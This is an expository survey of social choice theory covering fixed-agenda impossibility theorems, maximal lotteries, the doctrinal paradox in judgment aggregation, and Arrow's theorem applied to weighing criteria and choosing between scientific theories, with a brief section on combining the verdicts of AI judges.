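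### Fixing the set and fixing the order

Fixing the set of alternatives does not fix the order of votes, which legislators often call the "agenda." When the 11 voters vote on two alternatives and the winner then faces the third, the alternative that enters last always wins, so the order still decides the result. If a charter fixed the order permanently, the alternative placed last would keep this advantage.

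With four alternatives, this kind of voting can even violate weak Pareto. Suppose the fourth is D, the inferior copy of A that every voter ranks just below A. If A faces C first, C wins. B then beats C, and D beats B by 7 to 4. The group chooses D, although all 11 voters prefer A.

### An impossibility for a single set

In 1985 Vincenzo Denicolò showed that a different independence condition brings the impossibility back even for one fixed set. Duddy and Piggins (2020), in *A Foundation for Pareto Optimality*, set out his theorem. It covers any rule that chooses one or more alternatives from a set of at least three, whatever people's rankings are, and that satisfies two conditions:

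- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers x to y, the rule does not choose y.
- **Denicolò's independence:** if the rule chooses x but not y at one profile, it does not choose y at any profile where each person ranks x against y the same way.

Every such rule has a dictator. Whenever this person prefers x to y, the rule does not choose y.

Suppose a committee of two must choose from A, B and C, and the first member ranks them ACB and the second BAC. Both prefer A to C, so C is out. The rule can't choose both A and B and break the tie some other way, though that would seem fair. If it did, it would be choosing B and not C, so it would also have to reject C when the first member has CAB and the second has BCA, because neither has changed their mind about B and C. At this second profile both prefer C to A, so A is out too, and B wins alone. Neither member has changed their mind about A and B either,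 so the rule should have rejected A at the first profile. One member therefore has to prevail over the other. Duddy and Piggins's proof for larger groups narrows down the people with power, much as Arrow's does, until only one is left.

The condition is very strong because one result constrains every other election in which the voters rank a pair the same way. Suppose a rule elects B from the 11 voters' rankings. A must then lose whenever the same four voters prefer B to A and the other seven prefer A to B. If all 11 move C to last place, weak Pareto rules out C, so B wins even though seven voters prefer A. Similarly, a rule that elects A must let A defeat C with five voters for A and six for C, and a rule that elects C must let C defeat B with two voters for C and nine for B.

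Weaker versions of the condition lead to vetoes. Denicolò also considered a version that applies only when x is the sole choice, which allows an oligarchy whose members can jointly exclude an alternative and can each stop an alternative from winning alone if they prefer another. In *Veto in fixed agenda social choice correspondences*, Sánchez and Peris (1999) extended the veto theorems of Blau and Deb and of Blair and Pollak to a single set, and concluded that independence and Pareto conditions make individual vetoes unavoidable. In *Characterization of social choice sets in terms of individuals' maximal sets*, Peris and Sánchez (2001) then described what such rules choose in terms of each person's best alternatives.

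Duddy and Piggins propose a condition of intermediate strength. If the rule rejects x at some profile, it must choose an alternative y that excludes x at every profile where each person ranks x and y as they do in this one. Suppose the rule also treats people alike, never separates two alternatives that everyone finds equally good, and never chooses an alternative if another is better for someone and worse for nobody. Then it must choose every alternative that passes this Pareto test, which for the 11 voters means all three.

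Replacing Arrow's full ranking with a division into winners and losers doesn't avoid the impossibility. Duddy and Piggins (2022), in *Collective choice rules with social maximality*, show that it remains even if the group preference only has to put every winner above every loser, as long as the rule also satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and Arrow's independence.

### Whether to accept the condition

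Arrow's best argument for independence was that preferences about unavailable alternatives should not count. Charles Plott went further and argued that almost any workable procedure has to ignore them. Neither argument supports Denicolò's condition, because every alternative in a fixed set is available.

Duddy and Piggins suggest a two-part justification for their condition. First, if the group rejects x, it must consider some chosen alternative y better. Second, whether the group considers y better than x should depend only on how people rank those two. But the second part is Arrow's independence condition, and a group that will never choose between x and y alone has little need to judge that pair separately. So it is reasonable to reject their condition for a choice that really happens only once.

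That leaves plurality, instant runoff, the Borda count and many other rules, but it gives no help in choosing between them. Misreporting also remains a problem, since the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to a single set. Man and Takayama derive a related theorem, first proved by Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite, about a condition that looks harmless. If x wins and voters then change their rankings without moving any alternative from below x to above it, x must still win. With at least three alternatives, only a dictatorship satisfies both this condition and a mild unanimity condition. Plurality, for example, violates the first condition. It elects A from the 11 voters, but if the four BCA voters switch to CBA, C wins by 6 to 5, although A stays last on those ballots.

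### When a set is really fixed

A set of alternatives is fixed if none can leave or join it before the decision takes effect or in response to the decision. A town choosing among binding bids after the deadline has a nearly fixed set, but a hiring committee does not, because its first choice may decline the job.

Even a little variation in the set of candidates restores the impossibility. David Grether and Plott proved in 1982 that Arrow's conditions for choices still conflict if only large sets can arise, such as all ten candidates or any nine of them. Man and Takayama require only that choices from smaller sets be consistent with the choice from the full set. They show that this requirement, together with a unanimity condition and independence of infeasible alternatives, leads to a serial dictatorship, in which one person's favourites win and a second person breaks any ties, then a third,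 and so on. Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton asked only that a loser's withdrawal from the full list not change the winner. Under similar further conditions, one person then decides every election in which at most one candidate withdraws.

The list can also be unfair before it is fixed. Suppose someone splits A into two nearly identical proposals, and A's five supporters divide three to two between them. Under plurality, B now wins with four votes. Under the Borda count, the extra copy of A helped A win. So fixing the set protects the group only if the group can trust whoever decided how finely to divide the options. A language model's possible responses are an extreme case, since *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes them as effectively unbounded and often nearly identical in substance.

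One way to let the set vary is to require that one alternative, such as the status quo, is always available. Allan Gibbard, Aanund Hylland and John Weymark showed in 1987 that a rule can then satisfy all of Arrow's conditions for choices. In their example, as described by Le Breton and Weymark, the rule scores each alternative by the number of people who prefer it to the status quo minus the number who prefer the status quo, so adding or removing other alternatives doesn't change its score. The rule breaks ties in favour of the alternative with fewer opponents, and then by consulting the voters' rankings one after another.

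| Status quo | Scores | Elected |
|---|---|---|
| A | C +1, A 0, B −3 | C |
| B | A +3, B 0, C −7 | A |
| C | B +7, C 0, A −1 | B |

With A as the status quo, the 11 voters get C, although nine of them prefer B to C. The rule never compares B with C directly. The status quo therefore affects the result as much as the order of votes did.

### Maximal lotteries

A group facing a majority cycle could also choose at random, and the alternatives need not have equal chances. A maximal lottery sets the chances so that no other lottery beats it on average in pairwise votes. Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984.

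For the 11 voters, A's margin over B is 3 votes, B's over C is 7, and C's over A is 1. Let a, b and c be the chances of A, B and C. The lottery's average margin against each alternative is:

- against A: −3b + c
- against B: 3a − 7c
- against C: −a + 7b

None of these averages must be negative. Only a = 7/11, b = 1/11 and c = 3/11 satisfy this, and they make all three averages zero. Against A, for example, the lottery draws B one time in 11 and loses by 3 votes, and draws C three times in 11 and wins by 1 vote. Any other lottery is a mixture of A, B and C, so it can't beat this one either.

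A maximal lottery always exists. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) explains why with a game in which two players each name an alternative and the payoff is the majority margin between the two alternatives. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a random strategy that does not lose on average, and this strategy is a maximal lottery. Linear programming can find it efficiently. The maximal lottery is unique when the number of voters is odd and no ballot contains ties (*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, 2021). If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies the idea to AI training.

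Maximal lotteries also cope with added and split options. D, the copy of A, gets no chance, and the other chances stay the same. If someone replaces B with several variants that every voter ranks next to each other, the chances of A and C don't change. The variants share B's 1/11 in proportion to the chances they would have if they were the only alternatives. Brandl and colleagues prove that, given basic requirements such as unanimity and continuity, only maximal lotteries meet two conditions together. The first is that they always treat variants this way, and the second is that if two separate electorates choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they merge. No rule without randomness meets both conditions.

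### Drawing a voter instead

The group could instead draw one voter at random and adopt her favourite. This method, called random dictatorship, gives A a chance of 5/11, B 4/11 and C 2/11. Each draw makes one voter the dictator, but nobody knows in advance who it will be, and every voter is equally likely to be drawn.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 7/11 | 1/11 | 3/11 |
| Random voter | 5/11 | 4/11 | 2/11 |

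Letting a randomly drawn voter choose gives a result that loses to A by 10/11 of a vote on average, because it selects B too often. This method also usually leaves the result to chance even when there is a Condorcet winner.

The great advantage of drawing a voter, with equal or unequal chances, is that it never rewards misreporting. Gibbard's 1977 work implies that no other method has this property and also never selects an alternative that everyone ranks below another. Maximal lotteries do reward misreporting. Suppose one of the four BCA voters submits CBA. B's margin over C falls from 7 to 5, and the chances become 5/9 for A, 1/9 for B and 3/9 for C. By ranking her favourite lower, she has made it more likely to win and her least favourite less likely. If the group drew a voter instead, the same ballot would cut B's chance from 4/11 to 3/11.

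The case for maximal lotteries therefore depends more on the quality of the result. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) compares them with a standard of efficiency under which a lottery fails if some other lottery is more likely than not to give voters something they prefer. Efficiency applies this test to each voter separately, so a lottery does not fail if even one voter objects to the other lottery. Maximality applies the same test to a voter drawn at random.

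### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

In 1951 Arrow suggested that a broader idea of rationality, one that allowed random choices, might resolve the paradox. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), Brandl and Brandt show one way it can.

In this framework, both the people and the group have preferences over all lotteries on the alternatives. These preferences must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the chances can't reverse a strict preference, and convex, so that mixing lotteries preserves preferences. They must also satisfy a technical symmetry condition, but they need not be transitive. Independence requires that the group's preferences among lotteries over a set of alternatives depend only on people's preferences among those lotteries.

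Brandl and Brandt prove two theorems, which assume that people may rank the alternatives themselves in any way:

1. With at least four alternatives, a rule can treat people alike and satisfy independence and a strong Pareto condition only if everyone compares lotteries in one particular way. A person must prefer lottery p to lottery q exactly when p is more likely to give her the better alternative.
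2. With at least five alternatives and preferences of this kind, only one rule treats people alike and satisfies the other conditions. It prefers p to q when p has a positive average majority margin over q.

The group's most preferred lottery under this rule is the maximal lottery. Among single alternatives, the rule is the same as majority voting, so the 11 voters' group preference still forms a cycle. The theorems about vetoes assume that a group must avoid cycles to have a best choice. When all mixtures are available, continuity and convexity guarantee a best choice even if there are cycles.

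The restriction on personal preferences is severe because it excludes strength of preference. A voter who ranks A above B and B above C must prefer a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of C to B for certain, even if she thinks B is almost as good as A and C is a disaster. Most economists would expect her to weigh each outcome's utility by its probability. Brandl and Brandt show that if people do this, a rule can treat them alike and meet the other conditions only when each person sorts the alternatives into at most two classes, in which case the rule is approval voting.

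The required preferences can also be cyclic. Someone who ranks four alternatives ABCD must prefer C for certain to a 2/5 chance of A and a 3/5 chance of D, because C is better three times out of five. She must prefer that gamble to a 3/5 chance of B and a 2/5 chance of D, because it gives the better result with probability 10/25 and the worse one with probability 9/25. But she must also prefer this last gamble to C. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna in which people's choices showed such patterns. That makes the assumption less strange as psychology, but it is a weak reason to ignore how much a voter fears C. A designer who collects only rankings doesn't have that information, however, and may accept the assumption for lack of anything better.

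### Objections to chance

Brandl and colleagues concede that many people would regard a lottery for the US presidency as a failure of democracy. They reply that democratic Athens selected officials by lot, and that some choices need a random element. If half the voters prefer A and half prefer B, any non-random method of picking one must favour some voters or one of the alternatives. Maximal lotteries use chance for such ties and for majority cycles, and otherwise pick one alternative with certainty. In one simulation with 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% of the time with 50.

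Voters may also dislike risk. This matters less when a group decides often, as when colleagues choose where to have lunch, because over many draws each place is chosen about in proportion to its probability. A single decision, such as where to build a bridge, has no later draws to make up for a bad result.

Another difficulty is that the lottery is balanced only until the draw. If it selects A, six of the 11 voters would rather have C, and they could reject the result if the group voted on whether to accept it. The group therefore has to commit to the result beforehand and use a draw that the losers can check.

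Sometimes the group can divide what it is deciding about instead of using a lottery. If A, B and C are uses for a hall on 11 evenings, A could have seven, C three and B one. Brandl and Brandt give the example of 100 delegates with four budget proposals and a majority cycle. The best mixture is one sixth of the first proposal, one sixth of the second and two thirds of the third, which gives 25% of the money to education, 26.7% to transport, 30% to health and 18.3% to the military. But they point out that their assumptions exclude diminishing returns and any interaction between departments. In practice, a hospital with two thirds of its budget may provide much less than two thirds of its services.

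## Combining judgments and the reasons for them

Groups also have to combine people's views about what is true. A court, a hiring committee or a panel of climate scientists often has to answer several yes-or-no questions, where some answers commit the group to others. Majority voting can then give an inconsistent set of answers even when each member's own answers are consistent.

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

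| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1986) drew attention to this problem and called it the doctrinal paradox. They were concerned that the verdict depends on whether the court votes on the issues or on the case as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson had described something similar in 1837. In *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox*, Cohen discusses US Supreme Court cases with the same pattern, including *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*, which depended on two separate issues.

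The philosopher Philip Pettit pointed out that the problem can arise whenever a group votes on questions whose answers constrain each other, even without a legal doctrine. He called the general version the discursive dilemma. A group can let the majority settle every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can stay consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

### List and Pettit's theorem

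List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. They asked for a rule that turns people's judgments into group judgments that are complete (yes or no to every proposition), consistent, and closed under deduction, so that the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted. The rule should also meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** it works for every profile in which each person's judgments are complete, consistent and closed under deduction.
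- **Anonymity:** it treats people alike.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer on a proposition depends only on people's answers to that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule does all this if the group has to judge two unconnected propositions and whether both are true.

The court example contains most of the proof. By anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "he is not liable" each have two supporters out of three, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent. Rejecting all three means finding the defendant liable while denying that there was a contract, which is also inconsistent. For a larger odd number of judges, we can add pairs in which one judge accepts both premises and the other rejects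 both, which keeps the three counts equal. With an even number, the judges can split equally over liability, and the group must then accept both "liable" and "not liable" or neither.

Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees later showed that the impossibility remains if anonymity is weakened to non-dictatorship. The three-judge case shows why. If judges 1 and 3 can get a proposition accepted over judge 2's objection, and judges 2 and 3 can do so over judge 1's, the court must accept the contract and the breach, and therefore liability. Only judge 3 supports liability, so by systematicity judge 3 can get any proposition accepted alone. If judges 1 and 3 can't prevail against judge 2, then judge 2 can prevail alone. Likewise, if judges 2 and 3 can't prevail against judge 1, then judge 1 can. So under any such rule, one judge can overrule the other two on every proposition.

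### Arrow's theorem as a special case

A ranking is also a set of linked judgments. Each of the 11 voters (5 ABC, 4 BCA, 2 CAB) can be asked whether A is better than B, whether B is better than C, and whether A is better than C:

| Proposition | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | 7 | 4 |
| B is better than C | 9 | 2 |
| A is better than C | 5 | 6 |

Majorities accept the first two propositions and reject the third, as in the court. Here transitivity, rather than the law, requires anyone who accepts the first two to accept the third.

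In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (2005, final version 2007), Dietrich and List used this translation to derive Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties. Unrestricted domain becomes universal domain, and group ordering becomes the requirement that the group's judgments be complete and consistent. Weak Pareto becomes unanimity, meaning that the group accepts any proposition that everyone accepts. Independence requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on people's judgments on that proposition. It is weaker than systematicity because it allows the group to treat different propositions differently.

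For rankings, however, independence and unanimity together imply systematicity, for the same reason that a group decisive over one pair is decisive over every pair in the proof of Arrow's theorem. The decisive groups can then be narrowed down to a single person, who is a dictator.

### Which propositions lead to a dictator

Arrow's impossibility arises for rankings once there are three alternatives, but for judgments the number of propositions matters less than how they are linked. Theorists call the list of propositions an agenda, which is different from the agenda of available alternatives. The table gives a rule without a dictator, where one exists, for each of four agendas. Each rule must accept every consistent profile from an odd number of people, respect unanimity, and give complete and consistent judgments.

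| Propositions to judge | With independence | With systematicity |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better in each pair from A, B and C | None | None |
| There was a contract; there was a breach; he is liable | Say yes only if every judge does | None |
| Ann came; Bob came; both came or neither did | Say yes if an odd number of people do | The same rule |
| Carbon dioxide will exceed 600 parts per million; it will exceed 650 | Majority voting | Majority voting |

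The court can use the rule in the second row because the judges unanimously accept liability exactly when they unanimously accept both premises. For the three judges, the result is no contract, no breach and no liability. Each judge can block a finding but can't impose one. In a ranking, blocking "A is better than B" means imposing "B is better than A". In the court, a "no" on one question never forces a "yes" on another, so the power to block doesn't make any judge a dictator. The rule violates systematicity because one judge can establish that there was no contract, but it takes all three to establish that there was one.

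The odd-number rule for Ann and Bob is only a mathematical curiosity. If one person out of three thinks Ann came, the group concludes that she did, but if a second person agrees, it concludes that she didn't. A requirement that extra support never count against a proposition would exclude this rule.

Majority voting cannot produce a contradiction in the last row because no contradiction there involves more than two propositions. If majorities accepted two contradictory propositions, at least one person would be in both majorities and would have to accept both propositions. Majority voting can fail whenever some set of three or more propositions is inconsistent but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed, as with "contract", "breach" and "not liable".

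Letting the group leave some questions undecided helps little with agendas like rankings. If the group must still accept whatever follows from its judgments, independence and unanimity lead to an oligarchy, in which the group accepts only what all the oligarchs accept.

### Four procedures for the court

Some ways out of Arrow's theorem have close counterparts for judgments. Suppose people can stand in a row so that, on every proposition, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. Then the middle person's judgments win every majority vote, as with single-crossing rankings. The three judges can't stand in such a row, because each of them is alone on some question, so all three would have to be at an end. Requiring a large enough supermajority also prevents contradictions. With three propositions, the supermajority has to be more than two thirds, so all three judges would have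 to agree. They don't all agree on any of the propositions, so the court would decide nothing.

The usual procedures instead give up systematicity or leave questions open:

| Procedure | Contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote on the conclusion | Undecided | Undecided | No |
| Vote in order: liability, contract, breach | Yes | No | No |
| Vote in order: liability, breach, contract | No | Yes | No |
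| Choose the consistent set closest to the votes | Tied | Tied | Tied |

**Voting on the premises** gives the court a verdict supported by reasons, but it can produce a conclusion that everyone rejects. List and Pettit describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. The workers agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so each premise passes by two votes to one, and the group buys a device that all three oppose.

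A judge can also gain by misreporting her views under this procedure if she cares more about the verdict than about the court's stated reasons. Judge 1, for example, believes that there was a contract but no breach. If she says there was no contract, that premise fails and the defendant is not liable, which is the verdict she thinks is right. Whoever decides which propositions count as premises can also influence the verdict, and List and Pettit note that people often disagree about that choice.

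Pettit favours the premises because he thinks a group may impose a decision on its members only if it has committed itself to reasons for it. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, reply that this doesn't suit every decision. Patricia and Lisa choose restaurants by the quality of the food, and Jane by how near they are. Patricia thinks the bistro has better food, while Lisa and Jane think the rib house does. Patricia and Jane want to go to the bistro, which is nearer. A vote on reasons would choose quality as the test and then the rib house as better, so Jane's opinion of the food would defeat her own choice. That would be absurd for friends going out to dinner, who are combining preferences and owe nobody a justification, but much less so for a court, whose judges are trying to get the law and the facts right.

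**Voting on the conclusion** is a majority vote on a single question, so a judge who cares only about the verdict has no reason to misreport her view. But the court can't say whether there was a contract, so the losing party gets no explanation and lower courts get little guidance for later cases.

Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, suggest that judges faced with the paradox should discuss which of these two methods to use, considering for example whether the outcome or its rationale matters more, and then take a "metavote" on it. The proposal is weak because by then the judges know what each method will produce. Judges 1 and 2 both think the defendant is not liable, and they can outvote judge 3 in the metavote as easily as on the verdict. A rule adopted before the case would be harder to exploit.

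**A fixed order of priority** lets the majority settle each proposition in turn, unless earlier decisions have already settled it. In this example, whichever question comes last goes against the majority, so the person who sets the order can choose the outcome. Often the order depends on when the questions happen to arise. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Its earlier promises may have left it little choice, whatever its members now think of the cuts.

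**The distance-based procedure** chooses the consistent set of answers that contradicts the fewest of the judges' individual answers. Judge 1's set contradicts two answers from each colleague, a total of four. The sets of judges 2 and 3 also score four, while "no" to everything scores five. The three judges' own sets therefore tie, and the court needs a tie-break. When applied to rankings without ties, this procedure is the method that Young derived.

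This procedure doesn't require anyone to separate premises from conclusions, but its result depends on how the propositions are listed. Suppose a clerk adds "the defendant owes damages", which is true exactly when he is liable. Finding him liable now contradicts six answers, while adopting judge 1's or judge 2's view contradicts only five, so a redundant proposition has decided the case. Judge 1 can also break the original tie by answering "no" to everything, which makes judge 2's set of answers the closest.

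A rule is completely safe from such misreporting only if it satisfies independence and never lets extra support hurt a proposition. This is the best argument for independence here, because there would otherwise be little reason to ignore the judges' views on the contract and the breach when deciding on liability.

### Which procedure people prefer

In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, Bonnefon (2007) had 1,092 people read about seven administrators deciding whether to move an employee to a position that required someone young and trilingual. Four administrators thought she was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both. Participants saw all these judgments and said whether the administrators should vote on each criterion (the premises), which would give her the position, or on the whole profile (the conclusion), which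 would not.

Bonnefon varied between participants whether the position was much coveted or one that nobody wanted, and whether the second criterion was speaking three languages or having strong management experience, which is less likely in a young person.

| Position | Second criterion | Preferred voting on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Trilingual | 35% |
| Unwanted | Experienced | 42% |
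| Coveted | Trilingual | 50% |
| Coveted | Experienced | 52% |

People tended to prefer whichever procedure gave the employee the better outcome, and they were somewhat more willing to vote on separate criteria when few candidates could meet both. But how simple they found the procedures mattered much more, accounting for about 16% of the variation in their preferences, compared with 1.5% for whether the position was coveted and 0.5% for the criteria. Most found a vote on the whole profile simpler, though Bonnefon always described that procedure first, which may have helped it. People were not offered the distance-based procedure, which would have denied the employee the position, because giving it to her contradicts 11 of the administrators' 21 answers and the closest alternatives contradict nine.

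Designers take a risk if they let people choose a procedure after seeing the judgments, because some will choose it for the result it gives.

### Which procedure is more accurate

When there is a fact to find, a group can choose the procedure that is more likely to find it. Suppose each of the three judges is right about each premise 70% of the time, all their errors are independent, and they vote as they believe. The chances of a correct verdict are then:

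| The truth | Vote on premises | Vote on conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and breach | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of them | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the premises is better at finding liable defendants liable, and voting on the conclusion is better at clearing defendants who are not liable. The choice therefore depends partly on which mistake is worse. In large groups, voting on the premises has a clear advantage. A judge who is right about each premise 70% of the time recognises that both are true only 49% of the time, so a large enough court that votes on the conclusion will almost always clear a liable defendant.

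de Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, reach a milder conclusion for rational voters who all want the correct decision. Voting on premises uses their information better in a group of any finite size, but in large groups the gain is usually marginal. Such voters may have reason to depart from their own private verdict, which the calculation above doesn't allow. The advantage of premises is therefore largest where people simply report what they think.

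### Estimates instead of yes or no

The same conflict arises when people estimate quantities. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give the example of three experts forecasting a country's economy. GDP is output per worker multiplied by the number of workers, and each expert's figures are consistent with this.

| | Output per worker | Workers | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
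| Expert 1 | €116,000 | 25 million | €2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | €87,000 | 39 million | €3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,756 billion |
| Median | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,900 billion |

The median output per worker times the median number of workers is €2,756 billion, not €2,900 billion. Averages fail in the same way. Dietrich and List prove that no rule can avoid this problem if it meets five conditions. The rule accepts every consistent profile, treats people alike, is neutral when the group is divided between two sets of estimates, settles each quantity separately, and doesn't change its answer when someone comes to agree with it. The theorem applies whenever three or more quantities are linked as these are.

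The panel could settle the key quantities first and infer the rest, a remedy mentioned in the summary of the study in LMU's *How groups make good decisions*. This is premise voting with numbers, and it has the same weakness. If the panel multiplies the two medians, Expert 1 can raise the GDP forecast to €2,904 billion, almost exactly her own figure, by reporting 27.4 million workers instead of 25 million.

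Dietrich and List also give conditions under which the median of each quantity becomes almost certain to be correct as the group grows. People's errors must be independent and follow the same pattern, and each person must have less than a 50% chance of guessing too high and less than a 50% chance of guessing too low. Since the true values are consistent, contradictions between the medians also become rare.

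### Combining the judgments of AI models

Independence is hard to achieve in a panel of AI models. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out that models often have similar designs and share training data and prompts, and proves that majority voting can then perform worse than a method that accounts for this dependence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine AI judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent judges.

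Developers nevertheless often combine models by voting on the conclusion. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of systems in which several models debate a question, found that 46.4% of them decide by majority vote, usually on the final answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) examines the models' reasoning instead of only counting their answers, so a minority with the correct answer can prevail over a majority that shares a mistake. Voting on the premises instead would not solve this problem by itself, because if most of the models share a false belief about a premise, the majority vote on that premise will adopt it.

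## Combining criteria in place of people

A person deciding alone can face the same problem as a group if she judges the alternatives by several criteria. Each criterion gives a ranking of the alternatives, like a voter's, and she has to combine these rankings into one. Kenneth May, who had earlier characterised majority rule, used this idea to explain why one person's preferences might form a cycle.

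May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, whom he described like this:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Looks | y | z | x |
| Wealth | z | x | y |

The students saw only two of the partners at a time and had to pick one. Seventeen of them (27%) chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. May attributed this to their choosing whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria.

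The 27% means little by itself, because students choosing by coin toss would have produced a cycle a quarter of the time. But those cycles would have gone in each direction about equally often, and all 17 of the students' cycles went in the direction that May's explanation predicts. Later evidence is less favourable to him. In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, and four models with transitive preferences all fitted their choices better than four models that allowed cycles. So some people may count criteria, but most don't seem to choose a partner that way.

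Giving the criteria different weights doesn't solve the problem. If intelligence counts for 5, looks for 4 and wealth for 2, the result is the same cycle as with the 11 voters (5 ABC, 4 BCA, 2 CAB). With three criteria, the only way to rule out such cycles is to give one of them more than half the total weight, which makes it a dictator.

### When the theorem applies to criteria

Four questions help to decide whether Arrow's theorem applies to a choice between three or more alternatives:

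| Question | Answer that may avoid the theorem |
|---|---|
| Can each criterion rank the alternatives in any way? | No, and the rankings that are possible never cause a cycle |
| Do the criteria provide only rankings? | No, they also provide meaningful scores |
| Can scores on one criterion be compared with scores on another? | Yes |
| Must the comparison of two alternatives ignore all the others? | No |

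The second and third questions belong together because knowing the sizes of gains on each criterion doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility unless gains on different criteria can be compared. Sen showed this for people's utilities.

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that it makes no sense to require a rule for weighing moral reasons to handle every profile. Unlike a voter, who might have ranked the same candidates differently, a moral criterion can rank any given alternatives in only one way. If three plans for distributing a medicine would save 10, 20 and 30 lives, the criterion of saving more lives must rank the plan that saves 30 first and the plan that saves 10 last. Her argument works well for a single decision, but it is less clear that it works for a rule that someone will apply to many different sets of alternatives.

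Non-dictatorship also has a different justification here. A dictator is unfair to other people, but a criterion can't be treated unfairly. A hospital might reasonably rank treatments by survival first and use cost only to break ties. The practical objection to this rule is that a tiny improvement in survival would justify any cost.

### Choosing between scientific theories

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five criteria for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thought scientists could reasonably weigh them differently, so there were many acceptable rules for choosing a theory and no way to single one out. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argued that if Arrow's conditions are reasonable requirements for combining such criteria, there is no acceptable rule.

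Okasha thought each condition was as reasonable for criteria as for people. He would restrict the domain only if he had a specific reason to think some combinations of rankings can't occur.

An empiricist might reject non-dictatorship and let fit with the data decide, using simplicity only to break ties. Okasha replies that real data contain errors. A complicated curve that passes through every data point also follows the errors, so it may predict new data worse than a simpler curve that fits less closely. Scientists also can't always avoid the theorem by considering only two theories. Kuhn's examples mostly involved two, such as whether the Earth or the Sun is at the centre. But researchers who find that x and y are correlated have at least three explanations to compare: x causes y, y causes x, or something else causes both.

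Okasha thinks the most promising solution is to use more than rankings, as Sen proposed for people. Some statistical methods already do this. The Akaike Information Criterion measures fit by the logarithm of the probability a model gives the data, and subtracts one point for each adjustable parameter. Bayesians multiply a theory's prior probability by the probability it gives the evidence. A theory with a prior of 0.2 that gives the evidence a probability of 0.4 scores 0.08, so it beats one with a prior of 0.6 that gives the evidence a probability of 0.1, which scores 0.06.

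These methods work because statistical theory provides a rule for weighing fit against simplicity, or for combining a prior with evidence. No such rule exists for scope or fruitfulness. Kuhn thought scientists had only rankings to go by in the historically important cases. Stegenga (2015) went further, arguing that richer information can't free theory choice from the theorem. Boyer Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, considers grades instead of exact measurements. As with voters, grades would help only if they were comparable across criteria, so that a "good" for simplicity could be weighed against a "good" for accuracy.

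### Too few profiles for the theorem

In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) rejects unrestricted domain instead. The data don't affect which of two given theories is simpler, so simplicity can rank them in only one way. Fit depends on the data, but it can't produce every ranking either. Every straight line is a parabola with one parameter set to zero, so the best parabola always fits at least as well as the best line.

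Morreau illustrates this with a model in which each theory is a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. The closer any of a theory's worlds comes to a world the data allow, the better the theory fits the data. A theory is as complex as its simplest world. With seven theories and nine worlds that the data could include, there are 511 possible bodies of data and so at most 511 profiles. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways if ties are allowed, so an unrestricted domain with two criteria would contain 47,293² profiles, which is more than 2.2 billion. Arrow's theorem does not apply to a domain as small a part of this as the model's.

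But a related theorem can still apply. Morreau constructs an example with twelve theories, in four groups of three, and 52 possible bodies of data. Each group's ranking by simplicity is fixed, but the four groups cover all four possible patterns: all three tied, two tied for simplest, two tied for most complex, and no ties. For each group, 13 of the bodies of data produce all 13 possible rankings by fit. Every pattern of two rankings of three theories therefore occurs in some group, although no group has them all.

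Morreau proves that one criterion is a dictator under any rule for such a domain that satisfies weak Pareto and neutrality. Neutrality here is the condition used in the single-profile theorems, but applied across all the profiles.

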